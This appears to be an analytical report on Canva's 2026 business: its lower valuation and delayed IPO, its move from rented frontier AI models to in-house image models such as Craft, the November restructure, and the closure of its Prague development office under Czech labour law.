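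A ten-point drop in one year's growth can greatly reduce a company's value because investors are paying for its future revenue. Annual revenue of US$4 billion would grow to US$8.8 billion after three years at 30%, but to US$6.9 billion, or 21% less, after three years at 20%. A buyer who valued each dollar of that future revenue the same as before would pay 21% less for the company, which is close to the actual reductions. This calculation does not establish how the valuers reached their figures, and the fall in other software companies' shares probably influenced them too.

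Canva has recovered from a larger markdown. In 2022, Square Peg and Airtree joined Blackbird in cutting Canva's valuation by 36%, Startup Daily reported. By 2025 the valuation had passed its 2021 peak. The 2022 cut came during a general fall in technology valuations, so Canva could benefit when the market improved. The 2026 cut came after Canva lowered its own forecast. A better market would help, but investors will probably also want faster growth or evidence that the AI plans make money.

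Canva's expected IPO date had begun to slip before the forecast cut. In November 2025 Blackbird told its investors that Canva would be ready to list in the second half of 2026, according to Startup Daily's *Airwallex is Blackbird’s new Canva* (2025). By April 2026 Capital Brief described the planned listing as a year away. Obrecht also told Capital Brief that the target was 2027. In August Shilovsky judged a near-term listing increasingly unlikely, but Gordon repeated the 2027 target two weeks later.

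Canva can still list despite its lower valuations, but they make listing soon less attractive. At a valuation of US$31 billion to US$35 billion, investors who bought shares in August 2025 would have a paper loss, and employees would get less for their shares. New shareholders would also see the slow growth that the 20% forecast implies for the end of 2026. Tian told Shilovsky that slower growth and higher costs made a premium valuation "harder to defend", but that Canva could wait because it was profitable and had no urgent need to raise money from the public.

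Hernandez, an outsider, inferred that Canva had slowed the AI rollout partly to protect its profits before a listing. Perkins told Osmonbekov that Canva wanted to strengthen its business model, which is compatible with Hernandez's view, but the remarks Osmonbekov quoted did not mention an IPO.

The restructure could be interpreted the same way, since a smaller payroll would also raise profits. *Canva to restructure operations, affecting 22% of workforce as growth slows* (Betz, 2026) and *Canva affects 1,271 staff as growth slows for first time* (Wraight, 2026) connected it to slower growth instead, as the staff note did. Both explanations could be true, because a company preparing to list has reason to cut costs when growth slows.

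## Canva's shift to its own AI models

In August 2026 Perkins said that Canva had relied too heavily on frontier models, as 송 reported in *캔바, 디자인용 자체 이미지 모델 ‘크래프트’…구도·글자를 먼저 설계한 뒤 그린다* (2026). By then Canva had spent two years gathering the people and technology to replace some of those rented models with models it trains or owns and runs itself. Obrecht had explained to Gordon in April that, with so many users, "we have to own our models", along with the infrastructure that runs them.

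### Renting a model or running one

When Canva rents a frontier model, the laboratory that built it pays for the researchers, training and computers, and charges Canva for each request. The price has to cover the laboratory's inference cost, part of the training bill and some profit. If nobody uses a feature built on the model, Canva pays almost nothing. With an in-house model, Canva pays for the researchers and training before the first customer arrives. After that it pays only for computing, some of which costs money even when idle, for example at night.

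Whether to rent a model or build one depends largely on how many images Canva generates. Suppose a rented model costs 4 US cents an image and an in-house model costs a thirtieth of that, the ratio Canva claims for one of its image generators. Each image would then save about 3.9 cents. If researchers and training cost US$60 million a year, Canva would break even at about 1.55 billion images a year, or 4.25 million a day.

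The 4 cents and the US$60 million are invented, but the volume is realistic. Leonardo.AI, the Australian image-generation start-up that Canva bought in 2024, was making 4.5 million images a day within a year of its launch, according to Startup Daily. A company with a tenth of that volume would spend less by renting a model. The exact cost ratio matters less. If the in-house model were only five times cheaper instead of thirty, the break-even point would rise by about a fifth, to 5.1 million images a day.

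An in-house model can be much cheaper to run because it can be much smaller. An AI model answers each request with a long calculation that uses numbers called parameters, and a model with a tenth as many parameters needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic at each step. Frontier models need a great many parameters because customers use them for everything from tax questions to programming, but a model that only changes the style of a picture needs far fewer. Many image generators also start from random noise and refine it in steps, so a version that finishes in 4 steps instead of 40 saves about 90% of the computing. However, a specialised model is of little use outside its specialty, so one that turns photographs into watercolours can't also write their captions.

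Obrecht also told Gordon that Canva was exploring ways to run AI on users' own devices. Canva would then pay nothing for inference on those requests, but the models would have to be small enough to run on an ordinary laptop or phone.

### Easy requests and hard ones

A company can use more than one model, with software that sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. This technique is called routing. For example, the software might send a request to shorten a headline to the small model and a request to plan a month-long advertising campaign to the large one.

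If the small model costs 1 cent a request, the large one costs 20 cents, and 80% of requests are easy, the average cost is 4.8 cents, or 76% less than using the large model every time. But if the small model fails on a quarter of its requests and the software repeats them on the large one, the average rises to 8.8 cents, and some users wait for a bad result first.

Canva clearly uses several models, but its executives' public remarks do not establish that it routes requests by difficulty. Obrecht told Capital Brief that Canva had turned every feature into a command that its AI agent could issue, and had to give the agent an understanding of "what to call, when and which to call". This describes a choice between tools, such as an image generator and a spreadsheet maker. The April price list separates basic AI from premium models, but mainly by what the customer pays. Figma has been more open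 about mixing models. Its AI agent combines in-house and frontier models, according to 董. Canva probably does something similar, since routing is one of the simplest ways to cut the cost of a task.

### The companies Canva bought

Canva has been buying AI companies since 2021, when it acquired Kaleido, the Austrian company behind remove.bg, a website that removes the background from photographs. Background removal is a narrow task that a small model can do well.

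Buying Leonardo.AI was a much larger step towards general image generation. The company started in 2022 with images for video games, and Canva took on its 120 employees along with its executives, according to Tech.co's *Canva Buys Generative AI Start-Up Leonardo.Ai*. Leonardo had just released its own image model, Phoenix. Customers could also train a small model on a set of uploaded photographs so that the same character appeared in every new image, Fortune (2024) reported. Canva's research division, Canva Original Research and Exploration, grew out of the purchase and had more than 120 people by April 2026, according to Capital Brief.

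Phoenix's training data was a legal weakness. Adams told Fortune that Leonardo had trained the model on "publicly available" data and openly licensed material, but Fortune pointed out that this did not rule out copyrighted work copied from the web. Canva promises to cover its large business customers if someone sues them over such material, so it has an interest in knowing what went into a model, and training its own lets it control that.

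In April 2026 Canva bought Simtheory, a platform for building AI agents, and Ortto, which makes marketing automation software. Canva said the deals were part of becoming an "AI-first platform" for work and marketing. It bought the two companies only a week before it announced its own models that month, so they could hardly have contributed to those models, although Gordon groups them with Leonardo as investments that helped Canva produce its own. Leonardo brought people who could build AI models, while Simtheory's and Ortto's products organise work around them.

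### What the in-house models do

By October 2026 Canva and Leonardo had released at least six models between them. The table's speed and cost figures come from Canva's April 2026 announcement, which TechIntelPro reproduces. They compare each model with "comparable frontier alternatives".

| Model | Announced or listed | Task | Canva's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2024, by Leonardo | Generates images | – |
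| Canva Design Model | October 2025 | Generates designs that users can edit | – |
| Proteus | April 2026 | Applies a visual style to an image | 2 times faster, 23 times cheaper |
| Lucid Origin | April 2026 | Generates images | 5 times faster, 30 times cheaper |
| I2V | April 2026 | Turns a still image into a video | 7 times faster, 17 times cheaper |
| Canva Craft | October 2026 | Plans a layout, then generates the image | – |

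The Canva Design Model produces designs with separate, editable parts, while an ordinary image generator produces a flat image. Danny Wu, Canva's head of AI products, explained in The Letter Two's *Canva’s New Design Model and AI Assistant* (2025) that people making a presentation or a website want to adjust it and add to it, which is difficult with a flat image. Editable designs can also save Canva money, because a user can retype the date on a poster at almost no cost to the company, while correcting it in a flat image may take another AI request.

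Canva summarised its April figures as "up to 7x faster and 30x cheaper", but the two figures come from different models. The video model is seven times faster and 17 times cheaper, while Lucid Origin is five times faster and 30 times cheaper. Despite the gap between 17 and 30, the savings per request are similar, at 94% for the video model and 97% for Lucid Origin.

Canva's basis for comparison matters more. If it compared its own computing costs with the prices that laboratories charge, those prices include training, salaries and profit, which Canva's figure leaves out. That comparison is fair for deciding where to send the next request, but it overstates Canva's overall savings. According to *Canva launches AI 2.0 to turn prompts into editable designs* (Salivio, 2026), the research division had already grown to more than 100 people, and Canva has to pay them regardless of how many images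 its users make.

Canva also said that its first generation of models had taken more than two years to develop, but that it could now train, test and release a new one in "as little as a month". Faster development spreads the researchers' salaries over more models. But a month is the best case, and some of the quickest projects are probably revisions of existing models.

### Why the models did not prevent the cost problem

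Canva advertised cheap in-house models in April, but in August it blamed its slower rollout on expensive frontier models. 董 reported that the in-house models were not ready for the rollout. Canva had listed three of them at the launch, so "not ready" may mean that they were not yet good enough for the new product, or that Canva could not yet run them for enough users.

Another likely explanation is that Canva's cheaper models could do only part of an agent's work. All three models with published figures make or alter images and video, but an agent also needs a language model to understand the request, search for information, plan the work and write text. Canva's April figures do not cover a language model. If Canva rented frontier models for these tasks, cheaper images would have helped only a little. For example, if images made up 20% of the cost of a task, making them 30 times cheaper would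 reduce the total by about 19%.

Perkins later said that Canva had cut the cost per task by nearly 90%. A 30-fold saving on images could produce a 90% cut by itself only if images had made up about 93% of the cost, which is unlikely for an agent that also reads email and researches the news. Canva must have made the other steps cheaper too, perhaps with smaller language models, fewer steps per task or lower prices from its suppliers.

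In *Why Canva hit the brakes on its huge AI rollout* (John, 2026), Adams gave his account of the slowdown in September and urged other brands to look beyond the hype around the biggest AI models. The advice makes financial sense, because using a frontier model to resize a logo wastes money. It also suited Canva, which was about to release its own image model and had to explain to investors why its AI bill had been so high.

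Canva needed an in-house model that could compete on quality as well as cost. According to The Information, more of Canva's users had turned to ChatGPT after OpenAI released a better image model in April. Losing users to ChatGPT reduces Canva's computing costs, but also the number of people who might buy a subscription.

### Canva Craft

Canva released that model, Canva Craft, on 22 October 2026, six months after launching Canva AI 2.0 and 13 days before announcing the restructure. Leonardo's research team helped build the model, according to posttoday's *Canva เปิดตัว Canva Craft* (2026).

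Craft first uses a planning model to turn the request into a layout, which specifies the elements the picture needs, their size, and where they and the text should go. Another model then draws the image from this plan. An advertisement, for example, needs the product in a certain place, a legible headline and some empty space for a "buy now" button. General image generators often garble lettering, or change the whole picture when the user wants to change one detail. Craft can write text in 55 languages, and users can split the finished image into editable layers with Magic Layers, another Canva tool.

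Canva trained Craft on millions of templates made by human designers, drawn from its own library, instead of relying mainly on photographs. A café menu template, for example, shows how a designer spaces the prices and makes the headings stand out, which a photograph of a café does not. Few companies have so many finished designs, so the library may give Canva a lasting advantage over general AI laboratories. During Craft's development, designers and researchers compared more than 25,000 pairs of images from Craft and leading rivals.

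*Canva launches Craft* (Hale, 2026) describes Craft as Canva's first publicly available image generation model, although Canva had already listed Lucid Origin in April. The most likely reason for this description is that Lucid Origin came from Leonardo, while Canva designed and trained Craft under its own name.

The evidence for Craft's quality is encouraging but limited. Canva said the model entered in fourth place on DesignArena, a website where the public compares AI-made designs, making Canva the second-best laboratory for image generation. If the site ranks laboratories by their best model, the three models ahead of Craft must all come from one competitor. Craft came first for portraits and landscapes but fourth for product images. Those are odd strengths for a model built around layout and lettering, and small businesses probably need product advertisements more often than landscapes.

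In the launch claims that 송 relays, Canva gave no comparable figure for cost and promised only more control over it. Running two models for each image may well cost more than running one. 久遠 reported in *Canva、自社初の画像生成AIモデル「Craft」公開 構図を先に計画し2K出力* (2026) that Canva was also developing two faster versions, Craft-fast and Craft-ultrafast. This suggests that the first version was too slow or too expensive for some uses. Outside developers can also use Craft in their own software, and if they pay for it, Canva can spread the cost of training over more images.

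Canva still works with frontier laboratories. In April it expanded a partnership with Anthropic that brings its design tools into Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. When someone designs a poster in Claude, Anthropic presumably pays for much of the AI work and Canva supplies the editor.

### The dispute over Leonardo.AI

Leonardo, the source of much of Canva's research talent, became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. The Australian newspaper reported that Canva had "quietly benched" its AI video unit at Leonardo and that staff expected "many if not most" of the team to lose their jobs. Sources at Leonardo's North Sydney headquarters told the paper that Obrecht had told staff about possible job losses in a video call the week before.

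Capital Brief's *Canva rules out job cuts as part of Leonardo AI integration* reports that Canva rejected the whole account. The company said it was speeding up a planned integration of Leonardo and denied that it planned to cut jobs there. Lachlan Andrews, who runs Canva's corporate communications, said the company had not raised job losses with the team.

The two sides contradict each other about the video call, and outsiders cannot tell who is right without a recording. They disagree less about the restructuring. Canva had promised Leonardo independence when it bought the company, but by 2026 it was merging Leonardo into the rest of the business. Employees could reasonably have feared for their jobs even if Obrecht never mentioned cuts, because a merged company rarely needs two finance departments or two teams running similar websites.

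Linking Canva and Leonardo accounts had also let fraudsters collect free AI credits and resell them in 2026, according to Startup Daily reporting cited by 송. Before AI, a free Canva account had little resale value.

It is not publicly known how many Leonardo employees were among the 1,271 staff affected in November. Perkins wrote that Canva was "consolidating overlapping responsibilities", which could describe a team being integrated but could equally describe many other parts of the company. The launch of Craft is some evidence that Canva still valued Leonardo's researchers in late October, when Leonardo's co-founder JJ Fiasson was in charge of generative AI for all of Canva. It is weaker evidence that Canva valued the people who worked on Leonardo's video products or in its support teams.

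### How far the layoffs serve the shift

The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported that the restructure would set Canva up to build AI-related products, according to *Australian design company Canva restructure to impact 22 pct of workforce* (2026), an article by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua does not say what the ABC based this on.

Perkins came closest to linking the layoffs to AI development when she said that teams needed "the right mix of skills and experience for the chapter ahead", as quoted by The Information. Canva had spent the year rebuilding its product around AI, so those skills almost certainly include AI. But a company that wanted more salespeople could have said the same thing, and her statement does not connect any particular job loss to AI development.

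Even if the ABC is right, a merged product team could build new AI features with models rented from OpenAI or Anthropic, without Canva developing its own. Canva's research division has about 120 people, roughly 2% of the workforce, and the restructure affects more than ten times as many. Canva could double the division without reorganising the rest of the company, so a need for more model researchers cannot explain most of the cuts.

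A financial link between the layoffs and Canva's AI models is more plausible. If 635 people, half of the affected staff, left and each had cost US$150,000 a year, Canva would save about US$95 million annually. Giving each of them six months' pay would use up about half of the first year's saving. The rest would cover most of the US$60 million research budget in the earlier example, and in later years the saving would exceed that budget. These salaries and budgets are illustrative, and Canva has not said that it will spend the savings on AI.

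The timing is weak evidence too. Craft came out less than two weeks before the restructure, but Canva was already developing in-house models long before its growth slowed, when it was telling staff it had no plans for layoffs. Canva would probably have wanted its own models even without the layoffs, and its slower growth gave it a reason to cut costs whether or not it had those models.

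## How Canva is reorganising its teams

Most of the restructure concerns how Canva's employees work together. Perkins called this "refounding" the company, which Hinchliffe interpreted as an attempt to recover the agility of a younger start-up. Canva had already tried to simplify itself in January 2022, when it adopted the motto "Fewer Things Well". Its head of people, Jennie Rogerson, explained the motto to Burton as fewer goals, meetings and hires. But the company kept growing. It had 4,000 employees in October 2023, up from 1,000 three years earlier (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023, *Canva’s global head of people explains why the fast-growing graphic design startup*), and nearly 5,800 by November 2026.

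### One product organisation

Canva is combining its Product, Growth and Platform teams into a single "Product Org". Product teams at software companies usually build the features that customers use, growth teams attract users and persuade them to pay, and platform teams maintain shared systems such as accounts and payments. Perkins complained that improving one part of Canva often meant dealing with all three teams, with "more handovers and coordination than necessary" (quoted in Ingham, 2026, *Canva restructure hits 1,271 roles as growth slows*).

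Suppose Canva wants to change what happens when a free user runs out of AI credits halfway through a poster. Product has to change the editor, Growth the upgrade offer, and Platform the system that counts credits. Each group can start only when the previous one has finished, and then takes ten working days to get to the job and three to do it. The nine days of work would take 39 working days, or nearly eight weeks. A single team with all the necessary skills would wait ten days only once and finish in 19.

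The merger could remove jobs because one organisation needs fewer heads, planners and analysts than three separate groups, and fewer employees who spend much of the week coordinating work between them.

The reorganisation could also fail to change much. If Canva redraws the reporting lines but leaves the teams as they were, requests will still pass through the same three groups, only under one boss. Platform work might suffer too, since a new feature makes a better launch than a more reliable payment system. Makhana Mornings' *Canva’s reorganisation puts product ownership under scrutiny* (2026) raises another difficulty through the example of a made-up feature for promotional posters. One team in charge of the templates, editing and payment could make decisions more easily, but it would need a wider range of skills and have more to keep track of.

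### Coordination cost

Merging three groups into one seems to conflict with Perkins's wish for small teams. Whether it does depends on how Canva divides the new organisation, because people in large groups spend a lot of time keeping their work consistent with everyone else's.

This burden can grow faster than the group does. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each person can pair up with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Ten people have 45 possible pairs and 50 people have 1,225, so a group five times as large has about 27 times as many pairs.

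Dividing the 50 people into five teams of ten leaves 225 pairs within the teams. If the five team leaders also talk to one another, that adds ten pairs, for a total of 235, or 81% fewer than before. But 1,000 pairs of colleagues are now in different teams, and to solve a problem together they have to go through their leaders or wait for a meeting.

Small teams therefore save time only if the people who need each other most are on the same team. In the AI credits example, the old team boundaries separated three people working on the same screen. The merger lets Canva put them together if it builds the new teams around customers' tasks.

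The formula is only a rough guide because it counts every pair of people who could talk, and most employees deal regularly with only a few colleagues. One written announcement can reach 50 people, and clear documentation can save an engineer from asking anyone. Two people who disagree about a design may also waste more time than ten who agree. When Canva grew from 1,000 employees to 4,000, the number of possible pairs rose 16-fold, from about 500,000 to 8 million. The effort of running the company can't have risen nearly that much, or the company could not have kept operating.

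### Broader jobs and fewer managers

Perkins also told staff that Canva was "reducing subspecialisation", according to Information Age. Broader jobs should let teams do more of their own work without waiting for specialists elsewhere in the company.

They can also reduce the number of people it needs. Suppose three engineers each look after exporting designs in one format (video, PDF or slides), and each has enough work to fill 60% of their time. Together they have 1.8 people's worth of work, which two engineers could do without working any faster if both understood all three formats.

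That saving depends on how fast the two generalists work, however. If they are an eighth slower than the specialists, they will have slightly more work than they can handle. They may also miss problems a specialist would catch, such as a font that looks right on screen but prints badly. Canva had already broadened some jobs in 2025, when it dismissed most of its technical writers and gave more of the writing to engineers.

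Cutting management layers has a similar purpose. Perkins described it as "collapsing layers to broaden ownership", which means that the people doing the work should make more of the decisions. A group of 64 employees needs 21 managers in three layers if each manager supervises four people, but only nine managers in two layers if each supervises eight. The change removes 12 management jobs, and a proposal needs one fewer approval to reach the top. Some of the 12 managers might return to design or engineering, but others would leave.

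The remaining managers would have half as much time for each person. This is especially risky just after a reorganisation, when many employees have new duties and colleagues and need more help than usual.

Canva is also looking for duplicated work, some of which probably came with the companies it bought. Keys lists Serif, whose Affinity programs compete with Photoshop; the stock image libraries Pexels and Pixabay; the chart maker Flourish; and several AI businesses. Acquired companies often keep their own finance, support and engineering staff for years, and Canva was already merging Leonardo.AI into the rest of the business. The two image libraries are an obvious place to find overlap, but Ingham noted that Perkins did not break down the 1,271 by function or country.

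### More product teams in Sydney

Sydney will become the main base for more product teams and for other jobs that Canva thinks need close collaboration. Perkins said the company is making this change because it is hard to bring the right people together when staff work in 37 countries.

Time zones cause part of that difficulty. In November, 9 am in Sydney is 10 pm the previous evening in London, so people who work from nine to five in the two cities have no working hours in common. San Francisco shares three working hours with Sydney, and Manila shares five. If a designer in London asks a Sydney engineer a question at 2 pm, the answer arrives overnight. Five such exchanges take a working week, while two people at neighbouring desks might settle the same problem in ten minutes.

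The Straits Times refers to "central hubs" in the plural, so Canva may ask some people to move to cities other than Sydney.

Perkins promised "comprehensive support" for those who move, but an employee's partner may still need a new job, and a teenager may still have to leave school friends behind, even with a relocation allowance. Who leaves will therefore depend partly on family circumstances. Canva could lose the only engineer who understands an important old system because that engineer looks after elderly parents.

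Basing more teams in one city could also leave Canva with fewer product staff who live among its customers abroad. Makhana Mornings raised this concern about users in India. Researchers in Sydney can interview customers in Mumbai, but a colleague who lives in Mumbai is more likely to notice if a popular local payment method doesn't work properly.

### Office days from January 2027

Most hybrid employees will have to spend two to three days a week in an office from January 2027, although Keys adds that this will depend on local requirements. Perkins wants more people to work face to face.

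Three years earlier, Canva had decided against such a rule. In October 2023 it required attendance only from on-site workers such as kitchen staff, McGlauflin and Abrams reported, even though it had just opened offices in Austin, London and Melbourne. At that time, Canva classed employees as "hybrid" based on where they lived. In Sydney, this meant anyone within 100 kilometres of the office, and they could choose how often to come in. Canva paid for employees who lived further away to visit an office twice a year. Rogerson said the arrangement made people "feel trusted".

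Employees who chose their homes under the old policy may have long commutes under the new one. Someone who lives 90 kilometres from the Sydney office and takes an hour and a half each way would spend six to nine hours a week travelling.

Office time is useful only if colleagues are there on the same days. If two people each choose two days of the working week at random, there is a 30% chance they will have no day in common. If they each choose three, they always share at least one. Teams can solve this by agreeing on fixed days, but an employee whose closest colleagues are in another country may still commute to an office only to join a video call.

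The office rule doesn't cut any jobs directly, but some people may resign, and employers don't normally owe severance to people who resign. Ingham cites a British Chambers of Commerce survey in which 9% of firms had seen staff resign after removing remote working options. That figure doesn't show how many employees left, and it is weak evidence about Canva, whose hybrid staff will still be able to work from home two or three days a week. The people most likely to resign are those who can easily find another job, and they may be the ones Canva most wants to keep.

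Flexible working is unlikely to have caused much of Canva's slowdown. Annualised revenue grew by more than 40% in 2025, when staff were already spread around the world. Distance may matter more now that teams have to rebuild an AI product quickly than when they were improving an editor that already worked well. That is a reason to bring those particular teams together, but the office rule applies to most hybrid staff, whatever they work on.

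### Obrecht's message about Anthropic

Canva's leaders were worried about its pace well before the restructure. The clearest evidence is Obrecht's deleted Slack message, in which he told staff that Anthropic's 73 releases in 52 days were "the new bar". Capital Brief does not give the message's exact date, but places the 52 days between February and March 2026. If the period began on 1 February, it ended on 24 March, so Obrecht probably wrote the message in late March or early April.

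Obrecht's screenshot of a Google search highlighted Anthropic's headcount, which was about half of Canva's, and staff feared that cuts would follow. A spokesperson for Blind, an anonymous discussion site, told Capital Brief that Canva employees felt nervous and underappreciated.

The comparison was a poor measure of how productive Canva's staff were. Anthropic was shipping about 1.4 releases a day, and Canva would have needed around 150 releases in the same 52 days to match Anthropic's rate per employee. But a release can be a new AI model or a small change to a menu, so a company can raise its count by splitting its work into smaller pieces. The two companies also do different work, and a headcount from a Google search may be out of date for a fast-growing company.

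Obrecht may have meant only that Canva should work faster. He made a similar point in April, when he told Fortune (2026) that Canva would be disrupted if it did not disrupt itself. But highlighting the number of employees invited the staff's interpretation.

Canva's statement that it had no layoffs planned probably came before the mid-April launch of Canva AI 2.0, and about four months before the company told investors that growth would be slower than expected. Its circumstances therefore changed a good deal between that statement and the restructure.

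Brendan Humphreys, Canva's chief technology officer, left in June 2026, between the Slack message and the restructure. Canva therefore began reorganising its engineers without the executive who had been in charge of its technology, though the timing does not establish that his departure was related to the message or the restructure.

### Whether AI changed the teams Canva wants

Information Age has published the most direct report so far that AI is changing the skills and teams Canva wants, relying on an unnamed source. The magazine did not say which skills had become more or less valuable, or how large the new teams would be. Perkins's own remarks about skills and team size were vaguer.

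There are good reasons to think the unnamed source is right. A designer who can ask an AI tool to write simple code needs an engineer less often, which makes broad jobs more practical. AI could also reduce the time teams spend in meetings. If it let four engineers do the work of eight, the number of pairs who might need to coordinate would fall from 28 to six.

But Canva had reasons other than AI to make these changes. Perkins described small teams as a return to the company's "roots", and Canva's early teams were small long before generative AI could write useful code. Companies in any industry commonly cut management layers and merge duplicated departments when growth slows. AI probably influenced the design of the new teams, but the public evidence is too thin to attribute a particular number of job losses to it. Canva's job advertisements in 2027 should provide better evidence, especially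 if it starts hiring people to use AI tools for work previously split among several specialists.

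## The end of Canva's software development in Prague

The restructure seems to have all but closed Canva's development centre in Prague. Around 11 November 2026, a week after the announcement, Jan Sedlák reported in *Trh s AI má další oběť*, an article for the Czech news site Lupa.cz, that the centre was "in essence" ending. Canva had given notice to the great majority of the about 50 people who worked there, and they had a few days to leave.

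Sedlák attributes the closure report to Lupa's own information, which probably means unnamed sources. The article quotes nobody from the Prague office and includes no confirmation from Canva. StartupJobs' *Canva*, a profile on a Czech recruitment site, gives a similar headcount of 31 to 50 employees. The report also fits Canva's stated plan to bring product teams together in fewer places. It is credible but depends on one outlet.

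"In essence" could mean that a few people are staying. If 45 of the 50 received notice, Prague would have lost 90% of its staff. By comparison, the restructure affected 22% of Canva's employees worldwide, and some of them are keeping their jobs.

Canva was still recruiting for the office on 24 July 2026, when it advertised in *Workplace Experience Specialist* (2026) for someone to help look after the premises on Na Příkopě, a street in the historic centre. Canva would hardly have needed that person if it had already decided to empty the building, so it probably made the decision after late July, unless the recruiters did not yet know about it.

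### From Smartmockups to Canva's Czech team

The centre grew out of Smartmockups, a start-up that Ondřej Nekvinda and Lukáš Zajíc founded in 2016 in Liberec, in the north of the country. It built a library of mockups, realistic pictures of a design on a finished product. A candle seller, for example, can upload a label and see it on a photograph of a jar before printing anything. EU-Startups (2021) described a range of mockups from T-shirts to flyers. Online shops were an obvious market, because a seller can advertise a mug without making one or hiring a photographer.

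Canva bought Smartmockups in February 2021 and announced the deal together with its purchase of the Austrian company Kaleido, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australia’s Canva Buys European Design Startups to Fuel Growth* (2021). Welcome to the Jungle's recruitment profile *Canva CZ* is almost certainly mistaken in placing the sale three years after Smartmockups' founding, which would be 2019.

Nekvinda, who also goes by Andrew, stayed on to lead Canva's Czech team and spent most of his time on its engineers. The team turned the start-up's product into a mockup generator that people could open from Canva's home page or while editing a design, according to another profile on Welcome to the Jungle. By March 2023 the team had a second product manager, who worked with an engineering group called "Mockup Experience".

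The Prague staff were therefore building part of Canva's main product, and if Canva keeps the mockup generator, someone else will have to maintain it. But mockups may have become less valuable to Canva, because general AI image generators can now put a logo on a mug. Canva has not attributed the end of development in Prague to that competition.

### How staff can leave in days and receive six months' pay

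Employees can leave the office months before their employment ends. Under the Czech Labour Code, an employee whose job becomes redundant normally has at least two months' notice. Since an amendment took effect in June 2025, the notice period has begun on the day the employee receives notice, instead of the first day of the following month. If the employer has no work for the employee during that period, it must still pay their average earnings. Someone who received notice on 6 November could leave the office for good that day and remain an employee until 6 January 2027.

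The law also requires severance pay of one to three months' average earnings, depending on length of service. Canva promised departing staff at least six months' salary, including whatever the law required. The published terms leave unclear whether the six months include pay for the notice period, which affects how much staff receive beyond the legal minimum. The table assumes that salary and average earnings are the same.

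| Time at the company | Legal severance | Notice pay | Canva's extra if notice pay counts | Canva's extra if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 1 to 2 years | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 2 years or more | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months |

An engineer who has worked there for three years and earns 100,000 Czech crowns a month (about US$4,800) would receive 600,000 crowns under Canva's minimum. The law already entitles that engineer to 500,000 crowns if notice pay is included. Canva's offer exceeds the legal minimum most for recent recruits and least for people who had been on the team since it was Smartmockups.

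The size of the cut also matters because Czech law has separate rules for collective redundancies. They apply when an employer with 20 to 100 employees gives notice to at least ten of them within 30 days because it is closing, moving or no longer needs their jobs. Employees are counted by the company that employs them, not by building. If a single Czech company employed all 50 people in Prague and gave notice to 40 within 30 days, that would be four times the threshold.

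Such an employer has to inform the trade union and works council in writing at least 30 days before it gives anyone notice, and discuss with them how to avoid or reduce the cuts. If neither body exists, it has to inform each affected employee instead. The employer also has to notify the Labour Office, the state employment agency, and send it a final report after the consultation. Jobs normally can't end until 30 days after the office receives that report.

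These rules are hard to reconcile with Lupa's report. If the Prague staff first learned of the plan on 4 November, a company following the collective procedure could not have given them notice until about 4 December, and their jobs would have lasted until early February 2027. Yet Sedlák wrote in November that most of them had already received notice.

Canva may have told the Prague staff before everyone else, but this is unlikely because companies usually keep such announcements secret. Sedlák may have used the Czech word for notice loosely, to describe employees who knew they would lose their jobs but had not yet received the formal document. Or Canva may have offered them agreements to leave. An agreement can end a job on any date both sides accept, even within days, and the employee still receives legal severance if the reason is redundancy. Agreements count towards the threshold of ten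 only if the employer also gives notice to at least five people. The public reports do not establish how Canva ended the jobs, or that it broke any rule.

### Why close a whole office?

Sedlák attributes the cuts mainly to AI. He writes that Canva defends the restructure by pointing to changes in the market, that AI is putting software companies under pressure, and that Canva needs capital because it is investing in AI tools. The first point resembles Perkins's remark about "new technology" in the staff note. Sedlák gives no source for the claim that Canva needs capital.

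Canva's need to save money after its growth slowed can explain why it cut jobs, but it is a weak explanation for emptying the Prague office. Cuts spread evenly across the company would have affected about 11 people there. If 45 employees each cost US$100,000 a year, cutting their jobs would save only US$4.5 million annually, or about 0.1% of Canva's annualised revenue. Cutting 45 jobs in Sydney would probably save more, since software developers there generally earn more than those in Prague.

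Canva's wish to gather product teams in Sydney explains the pattern better. Ordinary office hours in Prague, like those in London, do not overlap with Sydney's in November. Keeping half of the Prague team would not have solved that problem, and the remaining engineers would have had fewer colleagues nearby.

Canva's preference for Australia also predated its AI bill. Jennie Rogerson, the head of people, told the human resources publication UNLEASH (2023) that Canva had tried to build most of its product, design and engineering talent there. London was an exception because Canva had bought the chart maker Flourish, and anyone who wanted to work on data visualisation had to move to London. Prague seems to have had a similar role for mockups, which would explain how a small team on the other side of the world lasted more than five years.

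Canva probably became less willing to keep such exceptions in 2026. Perkins wanted fewer narrow specialisms and fewer scattered teams, and an office devoted largely to mockups was an example of both. AI may have made the change more urgent, because Canva was rebuilding its whole product around agents that had to work with every tool in it.

The Sydney explanation is probably incomplete, because a company that only wanted to seat the same people together would offer most of them a move. Sedlák reports that most of the Prague office got notice and that some of Canva's staff worldwide have the option to move, but doesn't say how many people in Prague were offered it. Canva therefore probably wanted fewer people as well as fewer locations. The desire to concentrate teams best explains why Prague lost nearly everyone, and slower growth helps explain why Canva did not move them all.

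Pipedrive, an Estonian maker of sales software, made a very similar choice at almost the same time. According to Daily Baltic's *Pipedrive plans sweeping cuts and fewer offices* (2026), its chief executive, Paulo Cunha, told staff in a letter in late October that the company would have fewer teams, management layers and locations, and would work more like the start-up it had once been. Pipedrive later said it would close its Prague office, which had about 40 people, and a much larger one in Lisbon. Daily Baltic's *Pipedrive to lay off 236 employees in Estonia* (2026) reported that Cunha wanted most core teams to share the same offices. But Pipedrive was also cutting 62% of its jobs in Estonia, where the company began.

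### Layoffs and unions in Czech software

Canva's Prague staff lost their jobs while several other technology employers in the Czech Republic were cutting jobs. Mews, a Czech company that makes software for hotels, announced that it would lay off about 15% of its 1,350 employees and gave AI as the reason. SUSE, a German company that develops the Linux operating system, planned to cut 10% of a workforce of about 2,400. Sedlák's *V Česku propouští další velká softwarová společnost* reported that 14 of the 181 people in SUSE's Czech branch were leaving, 13 of them against their will.

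The reasons these employers gave deserve the same caution as Canva's. SUSE cited AI and automation, but Sedlák reported that the cuts might have more to do with SUSE's owner, the investment firm EQT, which had been looking for a buyer and had reason to make the company more attractive.

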